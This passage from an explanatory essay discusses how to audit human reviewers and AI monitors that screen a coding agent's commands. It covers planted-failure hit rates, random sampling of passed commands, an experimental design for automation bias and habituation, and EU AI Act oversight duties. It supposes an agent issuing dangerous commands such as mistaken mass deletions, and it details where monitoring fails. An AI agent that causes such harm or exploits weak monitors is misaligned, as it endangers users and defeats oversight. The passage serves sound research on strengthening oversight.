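| Planted failures caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

Twenty cases are too few to distinguish this reviewer from one who catches half of all failures, so a manager who ranked staff on such scores would mostly be ranking them by luck. Combined results from many reviewers test a procedure better than they test any one person.

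The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because someone who refuses seven commands in ten at random will also catch about 14 of 20 planted failures. The company should therefore mix the planted failures with harmless commands that look similar, and count how many of the harmless ones the reviewer refuses. At least some of the failures should be ones the monitor lets through, since Anthropic's testers did worse on those than on the rest.

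### Sampling what the monitor passed

Planted failures measure how well a reviewer finds known problems. To estimate how many unknown problems the monitor misses, someone has to read a random sample of the cases it passed. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose their own cases will pick whatever looks interesting, and what they find will be a poor guide to the other cases.

If a reviewer reads 300 silently passed commands and finds nothing bad, the rule of thumb for clean records puts the rate of bad commands at no more than about 1%. This assumes that the reviewer misses nothing. For a reviewer with hit rate r who reads n commands, the bound is roughly

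3 / (n × r)

With a hit rate of 70%, it rises to about 1.4%. If the true hit rate is 48%, the lower end of the interval estimated from 20 planted failures, it rises to about 2.1%.

Even the 1% bound may be useless, because the agent in the earlier example issued only one dangerous command in 1,000 before any monitoring. Ruling out rates above 1% therefore can't show that the monitor caught anything. With the better monitor, about one silently passed command in 9,900 was dangerous. To confirm a rate that low, a perfect reviewer would have to read roughly 30,000 commands without finding a dangerous one, which would cost about $30,000 at $1 per command.

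Sampling becomes practical when reviewers focus on the actions where danger is concentrated. In that example, one in 20 mass deletions was a mistake. Among 300 mass deletions that the monitor passed, there would be between one and two mistakes on average if the monitor catches 90% of them, and about eight if it catches half. A reviewer who catches 70% of the remaining mistakes would find about one in the first case and five in the second, a large enough difference to alert the company to the weaker monitor in most samples. The company would learn nothing about dangers elsewhere, so it should also review a smaller sample of all actions.

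The people who read the sample shouldn't know what the monitor decided. The company can mix passed, flagged and planted cases in a single unlabeled queue, so that reviewers judge every case before they see the monitor's verdict. It can then measure the reviewers and the monitor on the same cases. Random sampling is a valid way to estimate error rates, but the belief that it also keeps reviewers alert rests on argument rather than experiments.

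### The experiment that would isolate the effect of monitoring

None of these procedures shows whether the monitor itself made people check less. To find out, researchers would have to give reviewers identical commands from the same agent and tell only some reviewers, chosen at random, that a monitor has already checked the commands.

Three groups would be enough for a basic version. The first would see all of the agent's commands and not be told about a monitor. The second would see only the commands that a monitor had passed, also without being told about it. The third would see the same passed commands and be told about the monitor. The difference between the second and third groups is the effect of knowing about the monitor. The difference between the first and second is the effect of having fewer failures to find, which the circuit-board experiment could not separate from the effect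 of the robot's presence.

The researchers should then vary the quality of the monitor and tell reviewers what it is. Suppose one command in ten is dangerous before filtering, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe commands. If the monitor catches 90% of dangerous commands, a command it doesn't flag has about a one in 90 chance of being dangerous. If it catches half, the chance is about one in 19. Reviewers who relax equally in both cases are responding to the monitor's presence and ignoring its quality. To judge whether they relax too much, the researchers would also have to specify how much effort a check takes and how much harm a miss does.

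Every few sessions, reviewers would estimate the residual risk and how likely the agent is to issue dangerous commands. The software would record how long they looked at each command and what they opened. Every group would be given the same planted failures, to measure which ones reviewers caught.

The more planted failures reviewers judge, the smaller the effect the experiment can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 50% to 40%, each group needs about 390 judgments of planted failures. If each reviewer judges ten, each group needs at least 39 reviewers, and probably many more, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

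A single session wouldn't be enough to measure how a monitor affects reviewers, since they may need weeks to get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour as people get used to an algorithm. They propose a design in which some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. If this design were used to study monitoring, the results in the tenth session might look like this invented example.

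| Reviewers in session ten | Planted failures caught |
|---|---|
| Never had a monitor | 60% |
| Have a monitor for the first time | 55% |
| Have had a monitor since session one | 40% |
| Had a monitor until session nine, then lost it | 50% |

The *immediate effect* is the five percentage points that reviewers' catch rate drops when a monitor first appears. The *habituation effect* is the further 15 points it drops as they get used to the monitor. Together these make the *global effect* of 20 points. The *skilling effect*, in the last row, is the difference between people who have worked with a monitor and lost it and people who never had one. The first group's catch rate is ten points lower. Bainbridge feared this loss of skill, which would matter when the classifier stops working.

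An experiment that tested only first-time users would measure a loss of five points and miss most of the harm. A simpler design, in which the same reviewer sees some commands with the monitor and some without, can also mislead. A reviewer who has become used to the monitor's silence may skim the unmonitored commands too, and if both kinds get equally poor attention, the monitor would appear to have no effect. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that their design avoids this bias but gives less precise estimates, because it spreads the reviewers over many groups. They also assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout, which would be hard to arrange with a commercial monitor that its maker keeps updating.

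### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

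These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside both groups.

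Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka taught one group of crews something close to this, and they still missed as many unannounced events as the other crews. A provider could therefore make overseers fully aware of the bias and still leave them poor at catching what the system fails to report. The duty to enable overseers to notice anomalies goes further. Providers could show directly that overseers can do this by planting failures, though Article 14 doesn't prescribe any such test.

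For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the article generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs did no better than students working alone, but they worked on the same task together, and one of them also had to do arithmetic. Separate confirmation may be what makes the legal requirement worth having, provided that the second person doesn't see the first one's answer.
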